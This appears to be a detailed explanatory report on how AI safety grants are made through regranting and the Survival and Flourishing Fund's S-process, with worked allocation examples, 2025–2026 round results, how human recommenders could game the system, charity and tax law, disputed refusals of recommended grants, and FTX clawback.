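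Vetoes also block good projects. If each of five committee members independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, and any one of them can block it, the committee will lose about 23% of its good projects. Most small grants in AI safety pay for a few months' salary, a plane ticket or something similar, where the worst likely result is waste. A Long-Term Future Fund manager estimated that the unilateralist's curse affects less than 10% of decisions, and was probably right to treat it as a problem for particular kinds of grants. A sensible rule would let regrantors act alone when the worst likely result is waste, and require a second opinion for work that could speed up dangerous technology.

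### Mistakes that nobody catches

Optimism also leads to ordinary bad grants. A project that several funders have turned down before it reaches a regrantor may have been unlucky, or it may be weak. A regrantor who does not ask whether others have rejected a project will tend to fund ones that better-informed people turned down. Nanda considered this before funding the blogging fellowship at *Asterisk*, and concluded that other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it.

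Reviewers are unlikely to notice when a harmless project has a poor plan, because the Future Fund screened mainly for harm and Manifund mainly checks eligibility. Personal contacts help regrantors find projects early, but they make the problem worse, because it is harder to judge a friend's project impartially. Manifund sets a higher bar for projects that a regrantor advises or is involved in, and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

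Some solo grantmakers are open about the limits of their view. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, and plans to make grants through Lightcone Commons. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms awarded $48,000, said the amounts reflected "only my single perspective", and asked readers to suggest improvements to the process and send work Harms should know about.

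Supporters of regranting reply that a failed $10,000 grant loses little money, and that a regrantor who keeps choosing badly will not get another budget. This is reasonable for someone spreading $100,000 over ten projects, but less so for someone who puts nearly all of it into one. It also depends on someone else controlling the next budget. Manifund can refuse to send a self-funded regrantor's grant, but it cannot discipline that person by withholding a top-up, because the regrantor supplies the money.

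## How does the S-process turn recommenders' judgements into grants?

In the S-process, a funder can see what every recommender would do with the money before committing any of it. A regrantor who chooses badly may lose the next budget, but by then the money has already been granted. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that seeing these choices in advance is the key message for donors, and that the fund has explained it badly. Even Chen, who had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) on Manifund's behalf, did not quite understand how its process worked.

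### What recommenders and funders enter

For each application they assess, recommenders draw a curve of what each further dollar would be worth, called a *marginal value function*, rather than proposing a grant size. In 2021 they set three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. The software doesn't let a curve rise, so a project's third $50,000 can never be valued above its second. This suits most projects, but not a team that needs $150,000 before it can hire anyone.

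The curves extend well beyond what most projects will receive, because recommenders do not know how much money the funder will direct through them. The fund can therefore use the same curves to advise other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed grants worth making beyond those Jaan Tallinn was paying for.

The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it is worth to follow each one's advice with another dollar. The software then allocates the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021:

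1. It finds the recommender through whom the funder most wants to spend the next $1,000.
2. It assigns that $1,000 to the project whose next dollar this recommender values most.
3. It moves along both curves, so that the recommender and the project each now have $1,000 more.
4. It repeats these steps until the money runs out.

In 2021 the list also had an imaginary project called "hold". Giving to it meant returning money to the funder for a later round.

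In step 2, the software counts what a project has received through every recommender. *Musing about preference allocation* (Carlson, 2023) shows why this matters with a general example. Suppose two assessors agree that charity A should get $50 and then charity B should get $50. If each assessor has $50 and ignores what the other gives, A gets $100 and B gets nothing. If they treat $50 as the total A should receive, each charity gets $50, and adding a third assessor with the same opinions doesn't change the result.

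### A worked example

Suppose recommenders A and B can each direct $100,000, and three projects could each use up to $100,000. For simplicity, the money moves in blocks of $50,000. The table shows the value each recommender puts on each block.

| Project | A: first $50,000 | A: second $50,000 | B: first $50,000 | B: second $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
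| Z | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

They take turns:

1. A funds X's first block, valued at 10.
2. B funds Y's first block, valued at 9.
3. A would have paid for Y's first block at 7, but B has already done so. A's best remaining choice is X's second block, at 4.
4. B chooses Z's first block, at 6, over Y's second, at 5.

X gets $100,000, and Y and Z get $50,000 each. The result is the same if B goes first.

Suppose the software averaged the two sets of values and funded the four blocks with the highest averages. It would choose Y's first block (8), X's first (6.5), Y's second (3.5) and Z's first (3.5). Y would get $100,000, and X and Z would get $50,000 each. X's second block, with an average of 2.5, would not be funded.

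X does better when the recommenders take turns because A champions it. B's low opinion of X has no effect, and wouldn't even if B thought X was harmful. On the Long-Term Future Fund's committee, which averaged scores, one strongly opposed manager could usually block a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately chose the opposite rule. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone.

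Taking turns also works even if recommenders use different scales. If A multiplied every value by ten, the grants would stay the same, because only a recommender's own ranking determines where their money goes. Averaging the values after that change would give $100,000 each to X and Y and nothing to Z, which is how A alone would have spent the $200,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2021, thought honest estimates of impact should differ between projects by factors of ten or more. In practice, everyone entered something closer to a ranking, and one person's numbers had no clear relation to another's.

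### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

Relying on champions can leave a widely liked project short of money. In the example, Y's second block has a higher average value than X's second block, but nobody funds it. The SFF partly corrects for this with the *Synthetic Mean Recommender*, a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's. The software weights the average so that nobody gains influence by entering larger numbers and each person counts equally. The funder can direct money through this simulated recommender, as it can through a person. If the simulated recommender had $50,000 to spend alongside A and B, Y would get its second block, and X and Z would keep what they had.

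In 2025 the simulated recommender directed $3.58 million to 31 of the round's 88 projects. About 42% of this went to three organizations: the research group FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. FAR AI received $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender and $63,000 from the six people on the Main Track. Thirty of the 88 projects, including the biosecurity group SecureBio ($754,000), got all their money from recommenders on a single track.

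Habryka told Chen that an AI recommender has also taken part in every round. The fund's 2025 list shows no money directed through that recommender.

### Discussion and the funder's last move

Recommenders revise their curves as they investigate and argue. In 2021 they began by declaring conflicts of interest and voting on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about a project but not fund it. The software then showed where recommenders disagreed most, and they voted on which disagreements to discuss. They kept changing their numbers until late in the last meeting.

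These discussions were the main protection against harmful grants, because no recommender could block another's choice. Mowshowitz recalled several organizations that some recommenders wanted to fund and others considered harmful. Many of them received nothing, so persuasion sometimes had the effect of a veto. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, although the project would still get the money. The recommenders unanimously gave up this right, because people would have taken a failure to use it as an endorsement of the grant. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values for harmful projects, where everyone could see them.

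The funder can read the notes and watch recordings of the discussions before settling the curves for each recommender. Suppose the funder values the first $50,000 spent through A at 10 and the second at 6, and the first $50,000 spent through B at 8 and the second at 7. The first $150,000 goes through A once and B twice, which gives each of the three projects $50,000. Another $50,000 would go through A and pay for the second half of X's grant. The funder can see that result and decide to stop at $150,000.

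In 2021, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money returned to the funders. Funders also keep the right to make grants the process did not recommend.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The SFF divides its main round into three tracks. The Main Track has six recommenders, and the other two have three each. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. Fairness Track recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. The table compares the fund's advance estimates with the amounts the recommenders on each track directed. The 2026 results are as of mid-October, after the fund had revised them down slightly.

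| Source | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M–$4M | $1.80M | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean | None | $3.58M | None | $10.40M |
| Total | $10M–$20M | $34.33M | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

The 2026 total covered 115 grants. Much of the growth came from Dustin Moskovitz joining as a second funder, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the top estimate for the whole round.

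The Freedom Track's $31.22 million was nearly eight times its top estimate. This was possible because the estimates are not caps and the track labels describe the recommenders rather than the projects. Applicants can flag their work for a track, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders on every track can evaluate every eligible application. If a Freedom Track recommender backs a project unrelated to freedom, the money still counts toward that track.

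In 2025, applications flagged for freedom received $11.82 million from all sources, so at least $2.17 million of what Freedom Track recommenders directed went to projects without that flag. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the totals by track were less meaningful.

In 2026 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for those on the Main Track. The track labels do not explain this difference. The funders may have found the Freedom Track recommenders' reasoning more persuasive, or those recommenders' curves may have stayed high at larger grant sizes, so the funders sent them more money before preferring someone else. The published totals are not enough to separate these explanations. Either way, the advertised budgets were a poor guide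 for applicants choosing a track.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges. Tallinn promises to match outside donations to a project at a set rate, up to a limit. The software raises the value of these projects to reflect the outside money they must attract. This is reasonable if a pledge brings in new donations, but it overstates the benefit if the donors would have given anyway. A past recipient of such a pledge, replying to *Lightcone Commons*, thought much of the matched money wasn't a result of the match.

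### How recommenders could game it

Taking turns rewards a recommender for letting others pay for popular projects. In the worked example, suppose B knows that A also likes Y. B could report a value of 5 for Y's first block instead of 9. A would fund X's first block, and B would fund Z's. A would then pay for Y's first block, which A values at 7, and B would pay for Y's second, which B values at 5. Y would get $100,000, and X and Z would get $50,000 each.

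B gains by making A pay for something they both wanted. This raises the value of the result from 19 under honest reporting to 23, measured by B's true values, and lowers it from 22 to 20 by A's values.

The trick can fail if B misjudges the others or has less money than expected. If A valued Y's first block at only 3, and the funder gave B only $50,000, B's money would go to Z, and Y would get nothing. Recommenders don't know their final budgets while they work, so they can't be sure the trick will work. But the 2021 recommenders could see a likely version of the final allocation before they finalized their numbers, which made it easier to guess what others would fund.

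Habryka relies on the funder to catch this kind of gaming, and told Chen that this was a reason for the funder to move last. A funder who reads B's notes might notice that B praised Y warmly but gave it a low number. The gaming would be harder to spot if B changed the notes too. Mowshowitz wrote that there were many ways to act strategically in 2021, but that everyone tried to be honest and cooperative. As a participant, he could have missed some quiet gaming, but recommenders had reasons to behave, because funders could send less money through someone they distrusted and did not have to invite that person back.

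Carlson found a subtler problem that arises even when assessors are honest. Suppose one assessor wants to split $100 between two charities as $25 and $75, while another wants $30 and $70. Even if the funder trusts the first assessor more, a process that works in stages can end at $30 and $70, because the assessor who wants more for a charity can keep adding to it after the other has stopped, and nobody can take the money back. For the SFF, this follows from letting champions decide, and it means a recommender's influence over a project can be much larger than their share of the budget.

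### What applicants learn to do

Mowshowitz thought the 2021 round encouraged applicants to ask for a lot of money and claim they could use even more. By default, the value of money to a project fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. Let *v* be the value of the first dollar, *L* the amount at which money stops being useful, and *c* the value of the recommender's next-best option. If one recommender decides alone, the project receives

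*L* × (1 − *c*/*v*).

If a project's first dollar is twice as good as the alternative, the project gets $100,000 when it can use up to $200,000 and $200,000 when it can use up to $400,000, so doubling the limit doubles the grant. Doubling the value of the first dollar, to four times the alternative, raises the grant only from half of the limit to three-quarters. An applicant who needs exactly $200,000 therefore has a reason to describe uses for $400,000. Recommenders could correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't correct enough.

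A project that had won a larger grant by claiming it could use the money was then under pressure to spend it, since saving the money might make it harder to raise more. Mowshowitz worried that this pushed groups to grow beyond what they could do well.

Applicants also gained from knowing insiders, because recommenders had too little time to study everyone and relied on impressions they already had or on people they trusted. But being too close to a recommender could reduce an applicant's funding. Mowshowitz had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, and believed this cost it a good deal of money. Exaggeration could also lead to a smaller grant. One organization probably received substantially less because it did not correct an invalid calculation of its impact.

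These incentives were strong partly because money was plentiful. The 2021 round distributed $9.6 million, and Mowshowitz thought that any one recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it unspent. A project mainly had to look better than doing nothing. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), Mowshowitz reported many great opportunities, whereas there had seemed to be few in 2021. Better competition raises *c* in the formula and makes quality count for more. Most projects that reach the recommenders still get something. The fund recommended 88 grants from about 120 proposals in 2025 and 115 from about 200 in 2026, though speculators had already screened nearly all of these proposals.

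### Complaints from a 2026 recommender

In July 2026, a Main Track recommender whom a colleague calls Zach published *SFF is very suboptimal*. Zach liked the basic idea of recommenders with different views competing to persuade the funders, but thought the fund carried it out badly. Zach's guess, made before the funders had settled that year's grants, was that the fund's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same money.

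The most important complaint was that recommenders did not always understand their own curves. One experienced recommender had entered curves that assigned no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant, and changed some of them after Zach objected. Another participant, possibly the one Zach had in mind, thought the numbers made more sense in context but endorsed the whole post. Such mistakes matter more in the S-process than on a committee, where a member who wants to give a project $2 million can say so. A recommender has to express that wish through a curve and trust the software to carry it out.

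Matching pledges made this harder. Zach wrote that the fund explained the details only at the very end, and that several recommenders had probably left the settings at their defaults. If so, the software may have raised the value of some projects in ways nobody intended.

Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the process, and replied to many of the points:

| Zach's complaint | Ashkie's reply |
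|---|---|
| The software regularly deleted changes to notes | The edit log showed one case of a note reverting to an earlier version and three of a note losing text; Zach could restore the earlier versions |
| Recommenders had no good way to divide the work | They could claim proposals for closer study; they had to skim about 200 but form opinions on only 50 |
| The application is so long that it puts off good projects | A shorter form would attract more careless applications |
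| The process takes five months from deadline to decision | Speculators approved more than $8 million in faster grants in April and May |
| The fund does not seem to interview users | It does, and would benefit from doing more |

The replies correct some details but mostly don't address the complaint about the curves. Ashkie conceded that the company does not consistently produce excellent software, and planned to collect feedback from recommenders after the round. One applicant was used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, and found the SFF's form much easier. But Chen, another applicant, called the SFF's application process the most complicated he had ever seen.

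Zach also thought recommenders paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money, and to whether Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would fund the applicant if the SFF did not. Recommenders can draw their curves without considering either. They can assign a project a lower value because another funder is likely to support it, but they have to know about that funder and remember to adjust for it.

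Other objections apply to any S-process. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that a foundation can assign someone to follow an organization for years and can offer money on condition that it changes its plans. Recommenders can express wishes, but an organization does not know whether those recommenders will have any influence the following year. The post originally overstated its case by claiming that the SFF had no institutional knowledge. A reply pointed out that three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return, and that the paid staff and speculators also carry knowledge over.

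Temporary recommenders also struggle to get new projects started. One commenter had been trying to do this in reproductive genetics, where each grant took at least days, and often weeks or months, of searching and networking. That work is hard to justify without a reliable budget. Speculators can do some of it, but the commenter thought their budgets were too small for biology.

### Lightcone Commons' version

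Habryka kept the central idea for Lightcone Commons but changed how participants enter their preferences and share costs. Each evaluator enters a *funding order*, a list of projects in order of priority, with how far to fund each before starting on the next. Funders make the same kind of list for evaluators and can also add projects to it directly. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

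Suppose one funder has $2 million to give, another has $1 million, and both want to give a project $100,000. The first pays about $66,700 and the second about $33,300. If the second funder wants the project to have $150,000, that funder also pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,300, which is more than the first funder pays.

For recommenders A and B, this rule gives a result between those of taking turns and averaging. They each pay $25,000 towards Y's first block. A also pays for X's first block and half of its second, while B pays for Z's first block and half of Y's second. X and Y get $75,000 each, and Z gets $50,000.

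The rule also stops B's trick from working. If B reports 5 instead of 9 for Y's first block, B still pays half, because B still wants Y funded. Hiding all interest in Y would gain B nothing in this example either, but if B had no use for Y's second block, doing so could save B $25,000 by leaving the first block to A. By default, all funders and evaluators can see one another's funding orders, which helps them notice suspicious rankings but also shows them which projects others are ready to pay for.

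Habryka removed several SFF rules that recommenders had found burdensome or confusing. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings. There are no tracks, and the software gives no bonus for matching pledges. These changes should lead to fewer unintended valuations, but funders will have more to check. Since evaluators can skip the debates, funders may have less criticism to read before choosing whom to follow. *Lightcone Commons* suggests that a funder spend about 10 hours if they don't trust any of the evaluators yet, and about 50 if they want to choose projects directly.

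At the end of a round, each funder sets a final budget and order. If one funder makes a change, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all the funders approve their grants. If the changes keep repeating without agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Any funder who then fails to pay within two months cannot take part again.

It's unclear whether this design makes evaluators more honest with funders. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that evaluators will tell funders what they want to hear because they compete for the funders' money. Habryka replied that they also criticize one another's evaluations, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and have reason to present a united front. Competition gives evaluators a motive to expose one another's mistakes, but it will not correct a mistake they all share with the funder.

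The first round's recommendations were due to be announced around October 23, 2026. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons had published no results by November 1. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, had announced that the funders had decided to give it $275,000.

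## Who is legally responsible, and who has the last word?

When Manifold Markets won $275,000 through Lightcone Commons, the funders, not the evaluators, made the decision. Part-time grantmakers in AI safety almost always "recommend" grants, even if they have their own budgets and nobody has ever overruled them, because the money belongs to someone else. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund, it belonged to a charity, which must keep the power to refuse a grant. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it belongs to donors who have not yet donated it.

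### Why a charity must be able to refuse

Americans can deduct gifts to charities but not to individual researchers. A donor might try to get around this by giving to a charity that has promised to pass the money on. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) addressed this in Revenue Ruling 63-252 (1963), using five examples of American charities that sent donations abroad. Donors lost the deduction if the charity's charter required it to hand the money over, or if the charity had agreed in advance to raise money for a foreign organization. They kept the deduction if the charity had reviewed the foreign project, approved it as part of its own mission, and retained full control of the money.

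Under Revenue Ruling 68-489, issued in 1968, a charity can pay an organization that is not a charity without endangering its own tax exemption. It must limit the money to specific projects that serve the charity's own purposes, keep control over how the recipient uses the money, and keep records showing that the use was charitable. Lawyers sum up these requirements as *discretion and control*.

Neither ruling stops a charity from following advice nearly every time, as long as it doesn't promise to. Manifund accordingly says that its regrantors recommend grants, and that it reviews the recommendations and pays. It usually defers to the regrantor, but it keeps the right to veto any grant. If a regrantor could force Manifund to pay, Manifund's donors would have a much weaker claim to a tax deduction.

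Fiscal sponsors need the same independence. Ashgro, which received the SFF's $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is responsible for how the laboratory spends it. A sponsor that merely forwarded the money would have the problem the IRS described in 1963. One grant can therefore involve a recommender who advises a funder, a funder who advises the charity holding the money, and a sponsor that must still decide whether the project fits its own purposes.

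### Donor-advised funds and private foundations

Stricter rules apply to donor-advised funds. Section 4966 of the Internal Revenue Code defines them by three features: the account is identified with particular donors' gifts, a charity owns and controls it, and the donor or someone the donor appoints expects to advise on how to spend or invest the money.

If such an account makes a grant to an individual, the charity owes a tax of 20% of the payment. Grants to companies and most other non-charities incur the same tax unless the purpose is charitable and the charity exercises *expenditure responsibility*, which means vetting the recipient, signing a written agreement, collecting reports on the spending and telling the IRS about the grant. An officer of the charity who approves a payment knowing it is taxable can owe another 5% of it, up to $10,000.

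A donor-advised fund can give to Manifund without this tax because Manifund is a public charity. Manifund can then support an individual if it makes that decision itself. It is less clear whether the tax applies when a donor adds money to one chosen regrantor's budget, or when regrantors fund their own budgets, because both arrangements look more like a donor appointing an adviser. If the IRS treated such a budget as a donor-advised fund, a $10,000 research stipend could cost the charity $2,000 in tax. A regrantor who decides alone would not qualify for the exception in Section 4966, which covers some committees that choose individuals for study or travel grants. The charity must appoint every member of such a committee, and the donors must not control it.

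Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face similar taxes under section 4945. A foundation owes 20% on grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes unless it selects recipients through an objective and nondiscriminatory procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. It also owes the tax on lobbying, and on grants to most organizations that are not public charities unless it exercises expenditure responsibility. If it fails to correct a forbidden payment, it can owe a further 100% of that payment.

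The rule on grants to individuals is a poor fit for regranting. Manifund wants regrantors to find people through personal contacts and act within days, but a foundation has to follow criteria it has already submitted to the government. A public charity has more freedom to fund someone only one expert has noticed, so it is better suited to running a regranting program.

British law leads to much the same result through different rules. It matters here because, for much of the LTFF's existence, the charity behind the fund operated through legal entities in both countries. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says in its guidance *The essential trustee* that trustees can delegate work but remain collectively responsible for decisions made with their authority. They therefore need to define what a committee may decide and check what it does.

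A charity's legal form also affects whether its trustees can let outsiders choose grants. Section 11 of the Trustee Act 2000 allows the trustees of a charitable trust to appoint agents to carry out decisions, invest money and raise funds, but not to choose grants. Trustees who want outsiders to choose grants need authority from the charity's governing document. Otherwise, they can take the outsiders' recommendations and make the decisions themselves. If the charity is a company, the rules on delegation are in its articles of association instead.

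### How the four bodies divide the power

The table shows who advises, who can refuse and who pays.

| Body | Who advises | Who can refuse | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Committee of fund managers | The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | CEA |
| Manifund | One regrantor, or several acting separately | Manifund | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders and speculators | The funders; Survival and Flourishing Corp can decline to facilitate | The funders' money, with the company signing grants to businesses |
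| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and direct grantors | Each funder, for that funder's own money; Lightcone can decline to process | Lightcone's nonprofit or its LLC, or the funder directly |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a "virtual fund" that organizes the process and publishes the results, but the money belongs to its funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. According to SFF, only the funders can adjust the outcome after the recommenders' final meeting. Funders have used this power to add money and to withhold it. The total SFF announced for one of its 2023 rounds included a grant that Tallinn made unilaterally to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beyond what the S-process had recommended.

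Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, handles grants to businesses. In a sample award letter, SFC uses the name Survival and Flourishing .Com, PBC. PBC stands for "public benefit corporation", a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The recipient accepts the money by signing the grant terms and returning them with bank details and a US tax form. Neither the recommenders nor the speculators are parties to that agreement.

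Funders on Lightcone Commons can pay through its nonprofit, through its limited liability company, or directly. An evaluator who proposes an organization that has not applied must supply basic information and do some checks against fraud. Final checks come when Lightcone tries to send the money. Oliver Habryka warned applicants in *Lightcone Commons* that a project could fail at that point, though he expected this to be very rare. Funders commit no money in advance and can leave at any time, so an evaluator's ranking is not binding until the funders lock in their budgets.

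### Grants that are legally hard

A grant to an established US charity for its ordinary work is the easy case, because the IRS has already accepted that the charity's purposes are charitable and its own board is responsible for the money. Part-time grantmakers often look for harder cases, such as a person with no organization, a company with a useful product, a policy project or a team in another country.

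When a grant goes to an individual, the payer has to show that the work is charitable and that the money did not simply enrich the recipient. The SFF avoids this problem by requiring independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. In its early years it left individuals to a sister entity, Survival and Flourishing Projects, which made smaller grants, according to *survival and flourishing*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Lightcone Commons itself decides whether an individual's project qualifies as charitable and, if so, provides the fiscal sponsorship. This helps newcomers, who would otherwise have to persuade a sponsor to accept them before they know whether they will be funded.

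**Companies.** A charity can pay a business to do something charitable, but the business's owners should not be the main beneficiaries. This helps explain why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires grantees by default to release their work under open licenses. If anyone can use a company's software, the public gets much of the benefit. The fund makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, such as for designs of components that reveal tampering. It can recommend money for companies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Companies elsewhere may face stricter open-source commitments or other legal restrictions, which the fund attributes to "US charity laws and norms".

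**Policy work.** Research on AI law is usually fine, but a US charity can't support a candidate for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its activities. Manifund generally doesn't allow grants for either. Groups organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby much more freely, but donors can't deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions. Lightcone's LLC can sign contracts with such groups, but that doesn't help a donor whose money is already in a charity or donor-advised fund, because that money is still subject to the limits on charitable funds. A donor who expects to support political work therefore has to plan for it before taking the deduction.

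**Foreign recipients.** An American payer has to satisfy US rules and sometimes the recipient country's too. The SFF can recommend grants to charities in any country except those considered adversarial to the United States. Habryka wrote that sending money to Russia or India had been close to impossible in his experience. A reader in India replied that the country's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act restricts donations from abroad, but not payments for services provided in the ordinary course of business. If so, Lightcone's LLC might be able to hire an Indian researcher to whom its nonprofit could not give a grant, though a researcher who has never sold research to foreign clients might not meet the "ordinary course of business" condition. Habryka called the reader's point fair, said that most of his experience was with grants, and promised to look into it.

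These cases were a problem for the LTFF because they made up much of what its managers wanted to do. Manifund reports that the outgoing managers partly blamed the fund's closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profits and policy-adjacent work. The manager who announced the closure said most grants were well within CEA's limits, but the unusual ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the time and risk. A lawyer may need as long to review an unusual $20,000 grant as an unusual $2 million one, and CEA was making many small grants.

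Almost every grant that reached CEA's legal check passed, but the manager had begun to leave out ideas that would be hard for CEA to handle. Counting refusals therefore understates CEA's influence over the fund. The manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable, since CEA would bear the consequences of a bad grant, and expected CEA's staff to make these harder grants easier for the fund's successor.

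### Recommendations that were not paid in 2026

The legal power to refuse became the subject of a public dispute in the SFF's 2026 round. On September 9, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the company had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended for funding. Manifund quotes him as admitting that the process also caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators".

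SFC gave two reasons for refusing grants. It did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and it did not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Few funders would object to the first reason, but the second requires predicting how the public will react, and people in AI safety disagree about whether blunt warnings help or do harm. A group that campaigns against AI companies might not know in advance whether SFC would consider its work inflammatory.

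SFC's general position is that it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It is most likely to object when it believes a grant's risks outweigh its benefits. SFC is on firm legal ground, because nobody can oblige a private company to process a payment it thinks harmful. However, the S-process deliberately lets one enthusiastic recommender get a project recommended even when others dislike it. This will produce controversial recommendations, and if SFC objects to some of them at the end, it brings back a veto that the recommenders themselves do not have.

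SFC set up an Advisory Organizations Panel in 2026 to get advice on contested cases. It invited organizations it had worked with or recommended for funding to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each organization could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments. Nine took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

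According to SFF, the panel has no decision-making power and plays no formal part in the S-process. SFC reads the panel's opinions and then makes its own decision. SFC at first told speculators and recommenders that the panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. Ashkie took responsibility for this mistake, which the company blamed on internal confusion about the panel's role.

That correction answers the complaint that outsiders had been given a veto, but the panel can still affect who gets money. SFC especially wants advice from organizations active in the same area as the proposed grant, which know the subject best but may also compete with the applicant for money, staff and attention. FAR AI, for example, is a large SFF grantee. Recusing members with conflicts of interest would be a further check. SFC typically tells recommenders and speculators how many opinions were positive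 or negative, but only its staff and the funders can see which organization said what. This lets panel members speak freely about their peers, but a recommender who sees four negative opinions can't tell whether they came from independent experts or from the applicant's rivals.

The evaluators' side of the dispute is less well documented. In July, one recommender wrote that the SFF had suggested not discussing the recommender's greatest concern in public until the fund settled its policy in September. The recommender did not say what the concern was, but the timing fits the dispute over the panel. Recommenders also have a practical reason to object to late refusals. If they learn before the final meeting that SFC will not handle a grant, they can raise their valuation of another project instead. After the meeting, they have to rely on the funders to redirect the money.

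SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disorder, because it thinks more grants would then carry serious risks. Applicants and recommenders would benefit if the company published its grounds for refusal before the next round opens, even if it had to leave some room for judgement.

In a second case, the SFF announced its recommendations on September 30 and three days later withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. According to Manifund, the fund said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the money. The published total for the round fell from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in about two weeks, presumably in part because of the withdrawal.

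The funders, rather than the recommenders or the panel, had the last word here. Even a published recommendation doesn't guarantee other applicants the money, and the SFF warns that details of its recommendations may change. A team that signs a lease or hires someone because of the announcement is taking a risk. Money from a speculation grant is much safer once it has arrived.

When funders refuse someone because of their conduct, someone also has to establish the facts. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (November 2026), Nathan Young, a Lightcone Commons evaluator, started a discussion about the mistakes of 2022 because he thought AI safety might be returning to a similar period of "freewheeling regranting". He wanted someone to build a system for reporting concerns, but did not know how to do this without discouraging people from speaking. Austin Chen of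 Manifund replied that the field should have an "AI safety court" whose findings different organizations could use. A shared court might spare each funder from investigating the same allegations, but it would also concentrate power, since one adverse finding could cut a person off from many funders that now decide separately.

Unlike SFC, Lightcone Commons has so far put no restrictions on what evaluators recommend. Habryka has much the same legal power to refuse a payment, but a funder can expect him to use it sparingly and can pay the recipient directly if he refuses.

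### When the donor goes bankrupt

A recipient may have to return a grant if the funder goes bankrupt. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the people managing a bankrupt estate can try to recover certain payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, which lawyers call *clawback*. They can do this if the payer intended to defraud its creditors or, whatever its intent, if it was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. The FTX Future Fund launched in early 2022 and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 that year, so all of the fund's grants fell within the two years.

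Grant recipients are in a weak position under this law. A supplier who sold FTX computers at a fair price can usually keep the payment because it gave equal value in return, but a researcher may have used a grant to do excellent work for the public without giving FTX anything its creditors could use. Good faith alone is not a full defense. The estate can also pursue people who received the money secondhand, although section 550 protects those who gave value for it in good faith without knowing that the original transfer could be reversed. An employee paid by a grant-funded charity is therefore much safer than the charity.

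In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients to return donations voluntarily. They warned that giving an equal sum to another charity would not protect a recipient from a claim, which mattered to people who felt they shouldn't keep the money but wanted it to do some good. In 2023 Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included CEA and EA Funds, agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything its two main entities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The settlement shows that the estate was willing to pursue charities for the full amount, but Effective Ventures was a large direct grantee, so we can't infer from it what a typical regrant recipient had to repay.

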